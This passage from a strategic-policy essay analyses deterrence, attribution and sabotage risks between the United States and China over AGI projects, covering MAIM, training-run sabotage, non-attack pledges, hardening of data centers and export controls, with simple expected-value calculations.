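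The report also weakens the case for the extreme options. It argues that AGI would not automatically bring dominance, because a state would still have to turn the technology into wealth and military power, which might prove unworkable or too expensive. It finds that AGI is becoming a higher priority for Beijing but is not the guiding aim of Chinese AI as it is in Silicon Valley. If both judgments are right, an attack would risk war to prevent an advantage that might never appear. And if AGI arrives gradually and out of sight, which Stokes considers possible, the phases he describes would have no clear boundaries and officials would not know which one they were in.

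*Military strikes on China's data centers*, published in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, called the use of force against civilian infrastructure "indistinguishable from terrorism" and suggested that such ideas could pass from think tanks into official policy. The article's anger was directed at bombing, which fits Stokes's belief that hacking causes less outrage, but a newspaper's emphasis is weak evidence of what a government would do. Stokes's report may also have given Chinese officials more reason to plan for sabotage themselves, since those who read it learned that a well-connected American analyst wants the Pentagon to rehearse stopping them.

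### Attribution and the threat of punishment

Karl Mueller asks how a state could discourage preventive attacks on its AI industry. Possible targets include laboratories, chip factories, power lines, the models themselves and the people who build them. He argues that what a victim can threaten in return depends on how extreme the attack is and how clearly the victim can trace it.

The threat of punishment is fairly believable against a large attack. Crippling America's many AI sites with missiles would take far more than a few low-casualty strikes. Few countries could attempt it, none could do it anonymously, and any attacker would have to consider both powers' nuclear arsenals. But Mueller is certain that an attack below some level of damage would carry little or no risk of a nuclear response, and that neither side would know in advance exactly where that level lies. An attacker who expects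 to stay hidden may be very hard to deter.

He adds that an attack small enough to deny is also likely to achieve less. This matters for AI because a government would risk sabotage to stop a rival from winning. A government that needs to delay its rival by two years may find that secret attacks can delay it by only two months. It then has to choose between an attack that won't achieve its aim and one it can't deny.

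Declaring a red line would not necessarily help. A precise one makes the threat more believable, but Mueller observes that it may also let an opponent go safely right up to the line, when a vaguer threat would have kept it farther away. This is a small-scale example of the stability–instability paradox, and it qualifies Hendrycks and Khoja's hope that talks could clarify the limits under MAIM. Clear limits reduce accidents, but they also show each government how far it can go without triggering a response.

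The threat of retaliation in kind may also fail to deter a state that is losing the race, which might gladly give up its own AI project to destroy the leader's. Mueller compares this to trading a rook for the opponent's queen. The leader would have to threaten something other than the trailing state's data centers, and its rival may doubt that it would escalate that far.

### When a training run goes wrong

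A victim has to notice sabotage before it can blame anyone, and large training runs often fail for ordinary reasons. Meta's paper on its Llama 3 models (2024) reports 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days of training on about 16,000 chips, or roughly one every three hours, mostly because of hardware faults. Most such failures are obvious, and engineers restart from a recent saved copy. Sabotage is harder to recognize when a run finishes normally but the model turns out worse than expected, because poor data or a mistaken idea could also explain the result. Iran's engineers faced a similar difficulty when the centrifuges at Natanz were sabotaged, because centrifuges there had always broken down from time to time.

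Experts convened by the Federation of American Scientists (2026) thought that security at many AI laboratories resembled that of a university or a startup, leaving them open to intrusions they would never detect.

Investigators who find sabotage still have to determine its purpose. A foreign agency might spoil a training run to embarrass a company before a product launch, to test whether its access works, or to retaliate for an unrelated act. The same act could also be the first step in a campaign to stop a bid for dominance, with missile strikes to follow if the sabotage fails. The damaged model would look the same in each case, so even a victim that could tell sabotage from espionage would not know whether to expect further attacks.

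Deciding whether to retaliate is hard because one possible mistake is much worse than the other. Suppose that ignoring the start of a real attack would do the victim 1,000 units of harm, that retaliating would stop the attack, and that retaliating over mere harassment would do 100. Retaliation is then the better choice whenever the chance of a real attack is above one in eleven. A government could think harassment ten times as likely as a real attack and still be close to retaliating.

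The risk of escalation depends partly on when the sabotage happens. If the sabotaged laboratory is years behind the leader, its government has little reason to suspect an attack on a bid for dominance, since it isn't making one. The same intrusion is alarming if the laboratory is about to hand its research over to AI. The victim knows how close it is to that point, but the saboteur may not, so a hacker who means only to annoy a competitor could spoil a training run that the other government regards as decisive and be surprised by the response.

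### Would a shared threat make sabotage more common?

A threat like MAIM could make sabotage more acceptable. Because governments would have announced in advance that they would interfere with dangerous projects, a state caught doing so could say that it was only enforcing the rules. Victims that accepted this explanation would retaliate less. Over time, states could apply the rules to smaller and smaller offenses, since any leading laboratory could make a bid for dominance and its rivals would decide when it had gone too far.

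The same announcement gives the victim a new reason to fear escalation, because a spoiled training run that would probably have been industrial sabotage before is now a step on a published ladder that ends in missile strikes.

The decision rule can be used to compare the two effects. Suppose covert sabotage is worth 8 to the saboteur after direct costs, and *D* is 200. The victim catches and identifies the saboteur three times in ten, and when it does, it escalates one time in ten. That makes *p* 0.03 and the expected loss 6, so the saboteur goes ahead. If the announced threat makes victims escalate one time in four, *p* rises to 0.075 and the expected loss to 15, and the saboteur holds back. If victims instead accept sabotage as enforcement and escalate only one time in twenty, the expected loss falls to 3, and sabotage worth between 3 and 6 also becomes worthwhile.

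I think the first effect is likelier between the United States and China, because a government that believed its rival was trying to stop it from building a decisive technology would not easily accept the attempt as legitimate. Iran never accepted the sabotage of its nuclear program, and by 2021 it was responding by enriching uranium further. But fewer acts of sabotage do not necessarily mean less danger. With ten acts a year at a *p* of 0.03, the chance that at least one escalates is about 26 percent. At a *p* of 0.075, the yearly risk is lower only if there are three or fewer acts.

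Much therefore depends on how many saboteurs would remain undeterred. The most likely to continue are governments that are desperate or expect never to be caught. Mueller's chapter suggests that China might also hold back for a reason unrelated to threats. It might prefer to let American companies pay for the breakthroughs and copy them quickly, which would make spying on their work a priority and wrecking it counterproductive.

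### Pledges not to attack

Under Mazarr's alternative to MAIM, the United States and China would first formally commit not to preempt each other's AI progress, and Washington would make this part of its declared doctrine. He accepts that there is too little trust for promises alone to solve the problem, and treats them as a base for other measures, such as cooperation against terrorists who use AI to make biological weapons.

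India and Pakistan made a pledge of this kind in 1988, when they agreed not to attack each other's nuclear installations. Every January 1 since 1992, they have exchanged lists of the sites it covers. Neither is publicly known to have broken the agreement, even during the Kargil war or the missile exchanges of May 2025. The agreement shows that rivals can put one class of target off limits even if they keep fighting. It may also have made their fighting slightly safer, and so slightly easier to start, though nothing suggests that either army took it into account.

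A pledge not to bomb reactors is easy to monitor because nobody can bomb one unnoticed. A promise not to sabotage training runs would be much weaker, since a state could break it for years without detection, and a state whose training run failed for ordinary reasons might wrongly suspect sabotage. A pledge not to launch missiles at data centers would work better, but such strikes are what deterrence already discourages most.

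Mazarr's call for restraint also conflicts with his wish for the greatest possible knowledge of AI programs in China and elsewhere. He says this knowledge will matter more than reports on foreign armies. Some of it would have to come from inside laboratories. A Chinese company that found an American intruder would have to believe that the intruder was there only to watch and that the American promise of restraint still held.

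Giving up preemption has another drawback: if a developer were losing control of its AI, a government that had promised never to interfere would have to break its promise or rely on the developer to stop in time. If the transition is as gradual as Mazarr expects, everyone would see smaller accidents first, as a warning. A pledge could also make an explicit exception for help that the developer requests.

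### Hardening and the Rideout strategy

Resilience is the main idea of both Mazarr's strategy and Frelinger and Mueller's proposal, AGI Rideout. The name recalls the nuclear planners' phrase for absorbing an attack before responding. Frelinger and Mueller want the United States to make its AI industry hard to disable and to develop defenses against the new weapons that a rival's AI might produce. Their aim is for the country to get through the transition whoever leads it, rather than to win the race or slow it down.

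Physically protecting data centers would be expensive. The Modern War Institute's *Data Center Warfare* reports that a single training run may soon need up to a gigawatt of electricity, enough for a city, and a site on that scale is hard to hide. Spreading the work over many sites slows it down, and duplicating equipment costs billions. Karl Mueller notes that a state pays for these measures in advance, whether or not anyone ever attacks, and that private companies may refuse to accept the lost efficiency. Protecting most of the system may achieve little, since an attacker can target any remaining weak point.

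Hardening deters low-cost attacks less than high-cost ones. If a hacking attempt costs 0.1 and success would be worth 50, cutting the chance of success from 10 percent to 1 percent still leaves an expected gain of 0.5, which exceeds the cost, so the hacker keeps trying. A missile campaign costs too much to be worth launching at those odds. Hardening might therefore stop the open attacks but leave much of the covert sabotage. This would look like the stability–instability paradox even though no government felt safer.

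Secure missiles brought neither superpower closer to victory, but a secure data center protects a project that may be close to it. If only the United States hardened its laboratories, China would lose its last means of stopping them and might be tempted to attack first, as Barak wanted Israel to do before Iran moved its work into the mountain. Under MAIM, projects would instead stay vulnerable and far from cities. Mueller mentions that a state could place valuable sites near civilians so that an attacker would expect a harsher response. These two siting choices move *p* in opposite directions.

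If both countries finished hardening their AI projects, neither could stop the other by sabotage, and the danger of an attack on a bid for dominance would fall. The paradox predicts that this would free lower-level rivalry, but it would free only acts that fear of such an attack now restrains, and few of the acts examined so far seem to fit that description. Hiring and distillation already carry almost no risk of escalation. Stealing model weights and spoiling training runs carry some, but the same defenses block both. Hackers who can't break into the laboratories may instead attack the power stations that supply them, which owners often defend poorly.

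The other half of rideout, protection against a rival's AI weapons, would lower the stakes of the race. In the earlier example, a theft was worth 28 to the thief, including 20 for its effect on the race, against an expected loss of 20, which left a gain of 8. If losing the race became survivable, the effect on the race might be worth only 5 and the loss from a fight over it might be only 100. The theft would then be worth 13 against an expected loss of 10, and the gain would shrink to 3. But victims with less at stake would probably also escalate less often. If *p* fell by half, the expected loss would be 5 and the gain would return to 8.

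Export controls are the most likely exception, because better security does not block them. A complete chip embargo might now seem dangerous to Washington partly because a cornered China could attack American data centers or Taiwan. If the data centers were safe, an embargo would look less risky. But American laboratories would still need chips from Taiwanese factories within range of Chinese missiles, so Washington would have a strong reason for caution until factories elsewhere could make enough of those chips.
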